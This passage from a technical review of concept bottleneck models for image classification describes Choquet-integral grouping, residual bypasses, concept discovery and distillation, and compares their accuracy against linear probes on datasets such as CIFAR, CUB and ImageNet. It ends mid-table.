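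The gains are larger than in the other experiment, where zeroing only the misleading concept's weight added 3.0 points for PCBM and 1.5 for PCBM-h. This may be because participants could also delete related concepts, which would remove more of the misleading information. However, the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the concepts in this study came from CLIP instead of labelled images. The gains are also uncertain because the replication failed to confirm the paper's claim about editing.

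### Grouping concepts with Choquet integrals

When two concepts are strongly correlated, a sparse linear layer may keep one and drop the other for no reason a user could see. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) instead merges such concepts into groups. In its example of a model that classifies cats, dogs and cars, CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so "tail" is active even in pictures that show only a cat's face.

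CHOQOLATE replaces the linear layer with two layers. One combines all the concepts into a few groups, called nodes, and the other combines the nodes into class scores. The experiments use eight nodes. Both layers use a formula from decision theory, the 2-additive Choquet integral, which allows pairs of inputs to interact:

C(u) = Σ a_j u_j + Σ (b_jl min(u_j, u_l) + c_jl max(u_j, u_l)).

The inputs u_j are concept scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the second sum covers all pairs of concepts. The weights a, b and c are never negative and sum to 1. In each pair, b multiplies the minimum, which is large only if both concepts score high, while c multiplies the maximum, for which one high score is enough, so the two concepts can substitute for each other.

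Suppose a node uses only "hair", with a score of 0.8, and "muzzle", with a score of 0.6. Let the single weights be 0.3 and 0.1, the weight on the minimum 0.2, and the weight on the maximum 0.4. The node's value is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74.

Each concept's share of the node is its own weight plus half the weight of every pair that includes it. This is its Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among inputs that interact. Here "hair" gets 0.3 + ½(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6 and "muzzle" gets 0.4. Users see each node as a word cloud, with each word sized by its concept's share.

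The researchers do not tell the model which concepts belong together. To explain why the nodes concentrate on a few concepts, they analyse a single layer whose weights come from a softmax over trainable numbers θ_i. If φ_i is the input or pair term that goes with weight w_i, the slope of the loss with respect to θ_i is

(p − y) w_i (φ_i − C),

where p is the predicted probability of the class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. A term with a small weight receives only small updates, so terms that lose out early tend to stay out. This derivation depends on the softmax rather than on the minimum and maximum, and would apply equally to LaBo if its softmax runs over concepts. It explains why weights concentrate better than it explains why they concentrate on related concepts.

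The eight nodes are quick to read, but they contain many weights. With n concepts, each node has n² weights, so the 226 bird concepts require 51,076 per node and about 409,000 in all. A linear layer for the same birds would have 45,200. Training therefore includes an absolute-value penalty on the pair weights. Because no weight is negative, a higher concept score can never lower a class's score in CHOQOLATE, a limitation it shares with LaBo.

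Kazmierczak and colleagues compare CHOQOLATE with PCBM, a sparse autoencoder and two other designs, all restricted to eight dimensions. CHOQOLATE was the most accurate on two small datasets, one of architectural styles and one of locations. It came second on a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, and on CUB, where it reached 34.2% against 35.8% for the best competitor. Yan's dictionary of 32 phrases reached 75.0% on CUB with a lower-resolution version of the same CLIP backbone, so eight dimensions are evidently too few for 200 bird species.

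Users can also delete concepts after training. To remove a concept from every node, they set its own weight and all its pair weights to zero, then rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. The researchers report that this worked about as well as methods that need retraining or labels for the cue on Waterbirds and CelebA, two standard tests in which a misleading cue accompanies the class. Users still have to identify every concept that carries the cue, because deleting one of several correlated concepts leaves the others in place.

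## Recovering lost accuracy with residual predictors and distillation

Editing weights by hand fixes individual mistakes, but most bottlenecks remain less accurate than a linear probe on the same backbone. PCBM-h closes most of this gap by adding a bypass that lets the prediction use the backbone's features directly. Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models (Res-CBM; Shang et al.) uses such a bypass only during training, to identify missing concepts. CBM-Suite trains its final layer by distillation from the linear probe, without a bypass.

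### Fitting a linear predictor to what the concepts miss

Yuksekgonul and colleagues build PCBM-h in sequence. They train a PCBM as usual, then freeze its concept vectors and final layer. Next they train a residual predictor, W_R f(x) + b_R, which turns the features straight into class scores, and add its output to the scores from the concepts. Training minimises the average of

L(W_F g(f(x)) + W_R f(x) + b_R, y)

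over the training images, where L is the cross-entropy loss and only W_R and b_R can change. A squared penalty discourages large weights in W_R.

In an earlier example, an image had the features (3, 4, 5) and scored 2 on "stripes" and 2.2 on "black and white", and neither concept vector used the third feature. Suppose the image shows a white tiger, and the final layer's weights on the two concepts are (0.5, 1) for "zebra" and (1, 0.5) for "tiger". "Zebra" scores 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 and "tiger" scores 2 + 1.1 = 3.1, so the PCBM predicts "zebra". Suppose the residual predictor then gives the third feature a weight of −0.1 for "zebra" and 0.1 for "tiger". This subtracts 0.5 from the "zebra" score and adds 0.5 to the "tiger" score, so PCBM-h predicts "tiger" by 3.6 to 2.7. The concept scores still favour "zebra", so the correct prediction depends on the residual term, which doesn't correspond to any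 named concept.

Training with cross-entropy fits the residual mainly to images that the concepts misclassify. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is the predicted probability of that class minus 1. If the concepts already give the class a probability of 0.95, the gradient is −0.05, but if they give it 0.10, the gradient is −0.90, which is 18 times as large in magnitude. The same W_R applies to every image, though, so a change that corrects one prediction also shifts the scores of other images.

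The table shows how much lost performance PCBM-h recovered. It reports accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, and area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where guessing scores 0.5, for the two skin-lesion datasets.

| Dataset | Concept vectors | Original model | PCBM | PCBM-h | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Labelled images | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 85% |
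| CIFAR-10 | Text | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.874 | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labelled images | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Text | 0.701 | 0.600 | 0.691 | 90% |
| COCO-Stuff | Labelled images | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 | 93% |
| CUB | Labelled images | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 92% |
| HAM10000 | Labelled images | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 94% |
| SIIM-ISIC | Labelled images | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 76% |

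The SIIM-ISIC result is the least certain. Its standard error over ten runs is 0.056, nearly as large as the gain of 0.065.

A high recovery says little about the concepts, because PCBM-h can copy any linear probe whatever its concepts are. If G is the matrix of the concept layer, so that g(f(x)) = G f(x), then setting

W_R = W − W_F G

makes the two paths add up to W f(x), the scores of the probe W. On CIFAR-100 the original model is itself a linear probe, so the remaining gap between 0.680 and 0.701 comes from how the residual predictor was fitted, with its penalty and only ten passes through the data, and not from any limit on what PCBM-h can represent.

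Other groups have found gains of varying size from PCBM-h. Shang and colleagues trained their own PCBM-h on CIFAR-100 and reached 66.8% accuracy, against 53.8% for PCBM. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested PCBM-h on a synthetic dataset, animal photographs and two collections of chest x-rays, and found only a minor improvement over PCBM.

### How often the residual decides the prediction

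Tapli and colleagues reject bypasses like the one in PCBM-h because they add a black box to an interpretable model, so the reported accuracy is that of the two combined. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the residual predictor acts mainly where the concepts fail, and they test this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the 170 labelled concepts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues group the images by the PCBM's confidence in its prediction and count how often PCBM and PCBM-h choose the same class. The two models nearly always agree when the PCBM is confident, and the PCBM is usually right then. The models disagree mostly at low confidence, where the PCBM makes most of its mistakes. The residual also changes the confidence less when the PCBM is confident. They conclude that the residual changes predictions only to fix mistakes.

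Even if that is right, the residual determines many predictions. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, of which the PCBM classifies about 5,200 correctly and PCBM-h about 6,800. At least 1,600 of PCBM-h's correct answers, or nearly a quarter, would therefore be wrong without the residual. On CIFAR-10 the share is about 11%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient and suggest that future work could limit it explicitly.

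*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a measure called the Sidechannel Independence Score. The score is the share of images for which a model predicts the same class when its bypass is active as when the bypass is fixed at a value that does not depend on the image. Debot and Marra did not test PCBM-h, but its published accuracies imply that its predictions can match those of its concept path alone on at most about 84% of CIFAR-100 images.

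Debot and Marra tested other models with bypasses on celebrity faces and on sums of two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even some whose concepts were sufficient for the task without the bypass. Fitting the concept path to the labels separately from the bypass, as Res-CBM does and much as PCBM-h does, raised the score only slightly. A penalty on disagreement between the two modes worked better. In a linear model that judged whether a face was young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed features to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

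A bypass can make up for the limits of a linear final layer as well as for missing concepts. Suppose a class applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts contain all the necessary information, but a linear layer cannot express this rule, so the model will use the bypass to do so. Adding more simple concepts would not necessarily reduce its reliance on the bypass.

### Replacing unnamed vectors with named concepts

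Res-CBM is designed to express the contents of the bypass in words. It starts from a base list of general concepts and ConceptNet terms for the classes, and has a much larger pool of candidate words made up of the nouns and adjectives from a dataset of scene descriptions. Shang and colleagues prefer single words because many classes can share them and CLIP is more likely to recognise them.

1. They add a small number of trainable vectors in CLIP's feature space, with random starting values and no names. An image's projections onto these vectors go through a second linear classifier, whose output is added to the class scores from the base concepts.
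2. For each batch of images, they train the concept classifier alone to predict the class. They then hold it fixed while they train the unnamed vectors and their classifier to improve the combined prediction.
3. They remove one unnamed vector and put a new one on the concept side. This vector starts at the average of the base concepts' text vectors, plus some noise. Training moves it towards a direction that improves classification and lies close to candidate words.
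4. They repeat this until named concepts have replaced all the unnamed vectors.

In step 3, an extra loss pushes the new vector towards real words. It equals 1 minus the average cosine between the vector and its M nearest candidates. Suppose M is 5 and the cosines are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.68, so the loss is 0.32, which adds 0.032 to the classification loss at the usual weight of 0.1. If the weight is too low, the vector ends up far from every word, and Shang and colleagues compare the resulting choice to picking concepts at random. If the weight is too high, or M is 1, the vector settles on a nearby word before it can find a more useful one.

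The unnamed vectors pass much less information to the classifier than PCBM-h's residual does, since ten vectors add only ten numbers per image and the residual uses every feature. But a few are often enough. When Shang and colleagues added them to LF-CBM on CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped improving at around 15 vectors.

The main comparison uses CLIP's ResNet-50 for every method. It also uses simplified versions of LF-CBM, without the trained concept layer, and LaBo, with the same kind of classifier as the other methods instead of its softmax weights.

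| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 80.44% | 175 | 53.79% | 440 |
| PCBM-h | 87.57% | 175 | 66.83% | 440 |
| LF-CBM | 86.77% | 143 | 67.45% | 892 |
| LaBo, 20 per class | 86.69% | 200 | 67.36% | 2,000 |
| Res-CBM | 88.03% | 247 | 67.91% | 387 |
| Linear probe | 88.58% | None | 69.95% | None |

Res-CBM is slightly more accurate than PCBM-h on both datasets and has no bypass in the finished model. Only 10 of its CIFAR-10 concepts and 15 of its CIFAR-100 concepts came from the discovery procedure. The table does not show how much those concepts contributed, because Res-CBM and PCBM also differ in their base concept lists and training procedures.

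Results on CUB and on LAD, a dataset of five groups of objects with human attribute labels, isolate the effect of concept discovery. The "human labels" column gives results for a bottleneck that Shang and colleagues trained on those labels with the same frozen backbone.

| Dataset | Res-CBM before discovery | Res-CBM after discovery | Human labels | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 78.97% | 89.79% | 89.64% | 94.32% |
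| Electronics | 77.09% | 80.45% | 78.26% | 86.61% |
| Fruit | 43.56% | 66.24% | 55.35% | 73.93% |
| Hairstyles | 14.29% | 38.62% | 33.88% | 49.24% |
| Vehicles | 75.48% | 83.01% | 79.07% | 86.71% |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.87% | 62.43% | 65.13% | 72.14% |

Discovery closed about 75% of the gap to the probe for fruit but only 21% for birds. General-purpose nouns and adjectives probably include few words for the small differences between bird species, and Shang and colleagues describe choosing a candidate list for such datasets as an unsolved problem. The method is also slow because it finds concepts one at a time.

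The discovered words include "nectar", which helped to separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough", which helped to separate hawthorns from peaches. Unlike the roughness of a fruit, nectar is rarely visible, so CLIP's score for it may reflect bees on flowers more than the nectar itself. The procedure selects words because they help to classify images, and it doesn't separately check that an image shows what the word describes.

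### Using a linear probe as a teacher

Tapli and colleagues keep every prediction inside the bottleneck. They train a linear probe on the backbone's features, then train the final layer to match both the probe's predictions and the correct labels. This is knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs.

The teacher gives the student a probability for every class, whereas a label gives only the correct class. Suppose the probe scores a photograph 4 for "cardinal", 2 for "house finch" and −2 for "car". A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. Dividing the scores by a temperature T = 2 first gives 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The higher temperature raises the probabilities of the wrong classes, which gives the student a stronger training signal that this cardinal looks more like a finch than a car.

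The final layer minimises

α × (cross-entropy + elastic-net penalty) + β × T² × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. Multiplying by T² offsets the weaker gradients that a high temperature produces. For ImageNet100, the 100-class subset of ImageNet, Tapli and colleagues set α and β to 1 and T to 2. For Places365 they raise β to 2.

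With a ResNet-50 backbone, distillation raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47% on ImageNet100, where the probe reached 91.30%, and from 33.64% to 35.44% on Places365, where the probe reached 47.33%. It closed 35% of the gap to the probe on ImageNet100 and 13% on Places365, much less than PCBM-h usually does. The teacher affects only the training of the final layer, so it can help find better weights for the concept scores but cannot restore information the scores have lost.

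Much of the gap on ImageNet100 comes from the ReLU in CBM-Suite's concept layer, as another test shows.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| With a ReLU | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The last figure differs slightly from the 85.47% in the main results. Removing the ReLU would raise accuracy more than distillation does, and doing both would bring the model within a percentage point of the probe's accuracy. Tapli and colleagues keep the ReLU because their linear models did just as well with meaningless concepts.

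### What each method costs the explanation

A PCBM-h explanation is incomplete because the residual's contribution to a class score is not expressed in terms of concepts. A user can still see how large that contribution is and remove it to recover the original PCBM. The concept weights are the same in both models, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that a concept's net effect may change when the residual is added.

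The residual can also weaken edits. In the experiments with a known misleading concept, deleting that concept and scaling up the remaining weights raised accuracy by 5.8 points for PCBM-h and 9.3 points for PCBM. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the difference to information about the concept that remains in the residual. In their user study, however, the two models' gains were nearly equal.

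Correcting one prediction can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the photograph in the tiger example shows a zebra in poor light, so that "black and white" scores only 0.2 while "stripes" still scores 2. The concepts then give "tiger" a score of 2.1 and "zebra" 1.2. Raising "black and white" to 2.2 makes a plain PCBM predict "zebra", by 3.2 to 3.1. In PCBM-h, the residual still adds 0.5 to the tiger score and subtracts 0.5 from the zebra score, so the prediction remains "tiger".

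The finished Res-CBM and the distilled model avoid this problem, because every part of a class score belongs to a named concept. Res-CBM adds concepts to the list, and their names need checking. Distillation doesn't change the list, but it trains the final layer to imitate a black box, so the layer can pick up the black box's shortcuts, as with the teacher in *AnyBottle*. Distillation may also make the final layer less sparse, because adding the teacher's term makes an unchanged elastic-net penalty relatively weaker. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need testing for class information hidden in the concept scores.

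Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the bypass but make it respond to corrections. Their model treats the concepts and the unnamed residual variables as jointly Gaussian and learns how they vary together. When a user changes a concept's value from μ_c to z_c, the expected value of a residual variable changes by

(covariance of the two / variance of the concept) × (z_c − μ_c).

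With a covariance of −0.3 and a variance of 1, for example, raising the concept by 2 lowers the residual variable by 0.6. During training, the model must also predict the class correctly after all its concepts are set to their true values, which discourages it from ignoring corrections. Marcou and colleagues tested the model on birds with 22 of the usual 112 concepts and on animals with nine of 85. They report that it is more accurate than competing concept models and that corrections remain effective. However, training requires a true label for every concept on every image, which the CLIP-based designs were meant to avoid.

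## Accuracy with full training data compared with black-box classifiers

A bottleneck model's accuracy depends heavily on its backbone, and papers use different backbones, so their headline figures are hard to compare. The main exception is CIFAR-100, where PCBM, LF-CBM, LaBo and a linear probe all use CLIP's frozen ResNet-50.

### CIFAR-100 on one backbone

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts | Final layer |
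|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, text concepts | 60.0% | 527 | Sparse, with a tuned penalty |
| LF-CBM | 65.13% | 824 | Sparse, 25 to 35 concepts per class |
| LaBo | 69.1% | About 5,000 | Dense, every concept for every class |
| Linear probe | 70.1% | None | Dense, directly on the features |

The gaps between the three bottlenecks are too large to be noise. PCBM's standard error is 0.3 points over ten runs, and LF-CBM's standard deviation is 0.12 points over three runs. The probe's figure also looks reliable, since Shang and colleagues got 69.95% when they trained their own probe.

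Accuracy rises with both the number of concepts and the density of the final layer, and the table does not separate their effects. Other results suggest that density explains most of LaBo's lead over LF-CBM. Without its sparsity penalty, LF-CBM reaches 67.93%, which closes about 70% of the gap. Shi and colleagues report that LF-CBM leads when both designs are limited to an average of five concepts per class, with 56.52% against LaBo's 44.82%. This limit puts LaBo at a disadvantage because it was designed to spread its weight over thousands of phrases. Even so, LaBo still leads on birds under the same limit, with 41.97% against 31.35%.

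The number of concepts explains less of the difference in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with the same backbone, LF-CBM reaches 86.40% with 128 concepts, while PCBM reaches 83.3% with 206. Cutting LaBo from 50 phrases per class to five lowers its accuracy by only 1.9 points on average over 11 datasets, with a larger CLIP backbone. If the drop were similar on CIFAR-100 with the smaller backbone, LaBo would still be about seven points ahead of PCBM while using 500 phrases, slightly fewer than PCBM's number of concepts.

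PCBM's last place is harder to explain. Its concepts come from ConceptNet, but LF-CBM reaches 63.62% with a ConceptNet list, so the concept source probably accounts for only about 1.5 of the five points between them. The rest could come from LF-CBM's trained concept layer, its filters or a difference in sparsity. When Shang and colleagues trained simplified versions of all three designs, PCBM was again far behind, but LF-CBM and LaBo were within 0.1 points of each other. The evidence for PCBM's last place therefore seems stronger than the evidence for the order of the other two.

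### Each design against its own baseline

For other datasets, the fairest measure is how far each bottleneck's accuracy falls below that of a black-box classifier on the same backbone. The following gaps are in percentage points.

| Design | Dataset | Backbone | Bottleneck | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, text | CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 83.3% | 88.8% | 5.5 |
| PCBM, text | CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 70.1% | 10.1 |
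| PCBM, labelled images | CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 58.8% | 61.2% | 2.4 |
| LF-CBM | CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 86.40% | 88.80% | 2.4 |
| LF-CBM | CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | 65.13% | 70.10% | 5.0 |
| LF-CBM | CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 74.31% | 76.70% | 2.4 |
| LF-CBM | Places365 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 43.68% | 48.56% | 4.9 |
| LF-CBM | ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 71.95% | 76.13% | 4.2 |
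| LaBo | Average of 11 datasets | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.72% | 87.38% | 1.7 |

LF-CBM loses 2.4 to 5.0 points of accuracy, and LaBo loses 1.7 on average. LaBo has a dense final layer, though, so its smaller loss does not make it the better design for someone who wants short explanations.

The black-box baseline also differs between rows of this table. For CIFAR and LaBo's datasets, it is a linear probe on frozen features. For CUB, and for LF-CBM on ImageNet, it is a network whose features were trained on the same classes. Fine-tuning a whole CLIP network would usually beat a linear probe, so the accuracy loss relative to the best available black box is probably larger than the gaps in the CLIP rows.

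A small gap in percentage points can also be a much larger relative increase in mistakes. On ImageNet, LF-CBM raises the error rate from 23.87% to 28.05%, about 18% more mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with CLIP's ViT-L/14, LaBo is 0.35 points less accurate than the probe, which misclassifies 1.90% of images, so LaBo also makes about 18% more mistakes.

### Figures that differ between papers

Oikarinen et al. and Yang et al. both compare their results with figures from an early version of the PCBM paper by Yuksekgonul et al., but the final version gives different figures.

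| PCBM result | Early version, as quoted | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled images | 70.5% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100, labelled images | 43.2% | 52.0% |
| CUB, labelled images | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, text | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100, text | 56.0% | 60.0% |

With the final PCBM figures, LF-CBM's lead over text-based PCBM on CIFAR-100 falls from 9.1 points to 5.1, and LaBo's falls from 13.1 to 9.1. On CIFAR-10, both leads grow by 1.2 points. The order of the designs stays the same, but the size of any quoted improvement for LaBo or LF-CBM depends on which PCBM figure it was measured against.

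The CUB baselines differ much more. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% accuracy for their original network, while Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.70% for theirs. Both describe a ResNet-18 trained on CUB from the same public collection, imgclsmob. A different version of the network or different cropping and resizing of the photographs could explain the discrepancy, but neither paper addresses it. The higher figure fits better with later work, since Srivastava and colleagues reached 75.79% with a bottleneck on a ResNet-18 trained on CUB.

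Oikarinen and colleagues point out that LF-CBM beats PCBM on birds even though PCBM uses expert concepts. LF-CBM is about 15 points more accurate, but each model falls 2.4 points below its own baseline, so nearly all of the difference comes from the baselines. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3's bird concepts are better than the experts' attributes. It does suggest that they are about as good for classification, which is notable because nobody labelled them.

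Tapli and colleagues compare CBM-Suite with published results for LaBo and LF-CBM. Adding the backbones to their table changes how it reads.

| Design | Backbone | CUB | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.00% | 86.82% | None | 83.97% |
| LF-CBM | ResNet-18 for CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 for the rest | 74.31% | 65.13% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
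| CBM-Suite | Perception Encoder, but unclear for CUB | 86.73% | 92.50% | 54.64% | 81.56% |

CBM-Suite is 27 points more accurate than LF-CBM on CIFAR-100, but its stronger backbone almost certainly accounts for most of the lead. A linear probe on LF-CBM's backbone reaches only 70.1%, more than 22 points below CBM-Suite.

Tapli and colleagues also tested CBM-Suite on Places365 with a ResNet-50, which is comparable to LF-CBM's backbone. It reached 35.44%, about eight points below LF-CBM's 43.68%, although the two papers' black-box baselines are similar at 47.33% and 48.56%. Changing to Perception Encoder raised CBM-Suite's accuracy by 19 points, putting it 11 points ahead of LF-CBM.

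The CUB result of 86.73% is the hardest to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about the backbone. The main text gives a ResNet-18, while the supplement lists Perception Encoder with CLIP's concept scores. A ResNet-18 seems unlikely, since 86.73% is ten points above the 76.70% that Oikarinen and colleagues report for a ResNet-18 without a bottleneck. If the backbone was Perception Encoder, the result should be compared with a Perception Encoder probe on CUB, which the paper does not report. A probe on CLIP's ViT-L/14 already reaches 84.5%, so a Perception Encoder probe could be well above 86.73%.

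A smaller problem is that the LaBo figures for CUB and CIFAR-100 match the validation results in Yang's paper rather than the test results, which are 81.90% and 86.04%. Using the test results would change CBM-Suite's leads by less than one percentage point.

### The same classes on four backbones

Tapli and colleagues also ran a much better-controlled comparison on ImageNet100. They combined four backbones with four sources of target scores for the concept layer and trained a linear probe on each backbone. DINOv2 and Franca are vision networks trained without text, while FLAIR, CLIP, SigLIP and SAIL match images with text.

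| Classifier | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.30% | 92.72% | 94.10% | 96.56% |
| Bottleneck, SigLIP scores | 90.12% | 91.74% | 93.68% | 96.14% |
| Bottleneck, CLIP scores | 89.16% | 92.22% | 93.66% | 95.84% |
| Bottleneck, FLAIR scores | 87.00% | 89.68% | 90.08% | 93.84% |
| Bottleneck, SAIL scores | 85.56% | 89.28% | 88.40% | 93.56% |

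The probe is more accurate on every backbone, but the best bottleneck comes within 1.2 points of it on ResNet-50 and within half a point on the other three. These bottlenecks seem to use both the ReLU and distillation, since the ResNet-50 result with SAIL matches the distilled non-linear model in the paper's ablation. With a good source of scores, a non-linear bottleneck can nearly match the probe's accuracy on this dataset.

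Switching the backbone from ResNet-50 to Perception Encoder raises the bottleneck's accuracy by six to eight points, depending on the scores used. Changing the scores while keeping the backbone fixed changes accuracy by 2.6 to 5.3 points. Even the least accurate Perception Encoder bottleneck, at 93.56%, is more accurate than the ResNet-50 probe. Using a newer backbone may therefore raise accuracy more than adding concepts lowers it, although it would also improve the black box.

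It is less clear that stronger backbones reduce the accuracy lost by using concepts. With SigLIP's scores, the gap between the bottleneck and the probe shrinks from 1.18 points on ResNet-50 to 0.42 on Perception Encoder, but the relative difference in errors hardly changes. The bottleneck makes about 14% more mistakes than the probe on ResNet-50 and 12% more on Perception Encoder. With SAIL's scores, it makes 66% more mistakes than the probe on ResNet-50 and 87% more on Perception Encoder.

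SAIL gives the lowest accuracy on every backbone, even though it best separates suitable concept lists from unsuitable ones by the paper's own measure of concept relevance. For ImageNet100, SAIL's entropy is 3.66 with a sensible concept list and 4.57 with random strings, while CLIP's values are 4.48 and 4.56.

### Recent designs on CLIP's ViT-L/14

Two other papers compare their concept bottleneck models with a linear probe on CLIP's largest vision transformer, LaBo's default backbone. He et al. (2025) used this backbone for V2C-CBM and also reran LaBo. Shi et al. (2026) used it for MM-CBM, a multimodal model that bases each class score on the five concepts that contribute most. The table shows how many points each bottleneck's accuracy falls below that of the linear probe in the same paper.

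| Dataset | LaBo, rerun | V2C-CBM | MM-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| CUB | 2.6 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Textures | 4.6 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Food | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | −0.1 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

V2C-CBM scores 1.3 points below the probe and LaBo scores 1.7 points below it, averaged over all ten datasets He and colleagues used, although LaBo is still ahead on aircraft and flowers. Both models use 50 concepts per class and a dense final layer.

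On ImageNet, the choice of design seems to have little effect on accuracy with this backbone. LaBo reaches 84.0%, V2C-CBM 84.1% and the probe 83.9%. He and colleagues also quote 83.4% for the gated model of Panousis and colleagues and 83.6% for DN-CBM, which names the units of a sparse autoencoder. The accuracies span only 0.7 points, although the designs get their concepts from sources as different as GPT-3, common English words and an autoencoder.

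MM-CBM averages 3.94 points below the probe over seven datasets, a larger loss than LaBo's or V2C-CBM's, but it shows the user every concept behind a class score. With CLIP's ResNet-50 and five concepts, it reaches 70.49% on ImageNet. Under a similar limit, two older designs, LaBo and the learned dictionary of Yan and colleagues, reach 24.27% and 3.77%.

Baselines vary here too, even with the same backbone. The probe's accuracy on food is 93.2% in He's paper and 95.2% in Shi's, probably because the papers split the photographs differently. MM-CBM, which is from Shi's paper, reaches 93.4%, which is higher than He's probe but 1.8 points below Shi's. Shi's paper also gives two results for MM-CBM on birds, 75.0% in the main comparison and 76.46% as the starting point for an experiment on correcting concepts.

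### Where the gap is largest

The accuracy gap between LaBo and black-box classifiers varies across 11 datasets, even with the same backbone and design. The table lists the datasets by number of training images.

| Dataset | Training images | Linear probe | LaBo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 2,820 | 81.68% | 77.30% | 4.38 |
| Satellite scenes | 3,150 | 94.98% | 91.22% | 3.76 |
| Aircraft | 3,334 | 64.03% | 61.42% | 2.61 |
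| Birds (CUB) | 3,994 | 84.54% | 81.90% | 2.64 |
| Flowers | 4,093 | 99.45% | 99.35% | 0.10 |
| Human actions | 7,639 | 90.67% | 90.11% | 0.56 |
| Skin lesions | 8,010 | 83.18% | 81.39% | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 98.10% | 97.75% | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 87.48% | 86.04% | 1.44 |
| Food | 50,500 | 93.17% | 92.45% | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 83.90% | 83.97% | −0.07 |

The four datasets with the fewest training images have the four largest gaps and account for nearly three quarters of the total gap. More images may help LaBo's final layer correct the initial weights it gets from GPT-3's phrases. On ImageNet, for example, LaBo trails the probe by 2.5 points when trained on 16 images per class but catches up when trained on the full set. Its lead of 0.07 points there amounts to 35 of the 50,000 validation images. Yang and colleagues had no separate test set for ImageNet and also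 used those images to choose their settings, so the result is best read as a tie.

Training-set size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Many classes of satellite scenes, textures, aircraft and birds also differ in ways that are hard to describe in a short phrase. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their ImageNet model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider because no concept on the list separated them. They also cite two snake species, since telling them apart may depend on fine patterns that are difficult to describe.

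The bird results of Shi and colleagues also point to missing concepts. A version of MM-CBM that never trains on the target dataset and uses a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts reaches 36.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 62.3% for ordinary CLIP. With concepts written for the dataset and training on its photographs, the gap to the corresponding black box falls from 26.0 points to 9.5. Shi and colleagues suggest that the general vocabulary lacks the attributes that distinguish bird species, although the added training probably also helps narrow the gap.

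The flower results fit this explanation less well. Yang and colleagues say that much of what GPT-3 writes about flowers is not visual, yet LaBo almost matches the probe on flowers. The probe classifies 99.45% of the images correctly, so CLIP's features must already separate the species very well. LaBo's 5,100 phrases probably provide enough useful directions in those features even if many of the descriptions are poor.

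Across all the designs, the largest gaps occur when the bottleneck is restricted. PCBM loses 18.1 points on CIFAR-100 when it has only 170 general concepts learned from labelled images. CBM-Suite loses 11.9 points on Places365 with a ResNet-50, probably in large part because of the ReLU in its concept layer. MM-CBM loses 9.5 points on birds with five concepts per class score. LaBo and V2C-CBM, which have thousands of concepts on most datasets and a dense linear final layer, lose at most five points to the probe on ViT-L/14.

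## Accuracy with few training images per class

Bottlenecks are usually somewhat less accurate than a linear probe when there are many training images. With one or two images per class, LaBo is more accurate than the probe, and Yang and colleagues present this as their main result. However, their probe doesn't use the class names, and other CLIP classifiers that do use them are more accurate than LaBo.

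### LaBo against a linear probe

Yang and colleagues train LaBo and the probe on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen images per class (1-shot to 16-shot). Both models use CLIP's ViT-L/14, and the probe is a logistic regression on its image features. The table gives accuracy averaged over 11 datasets.

| Images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | LaBo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
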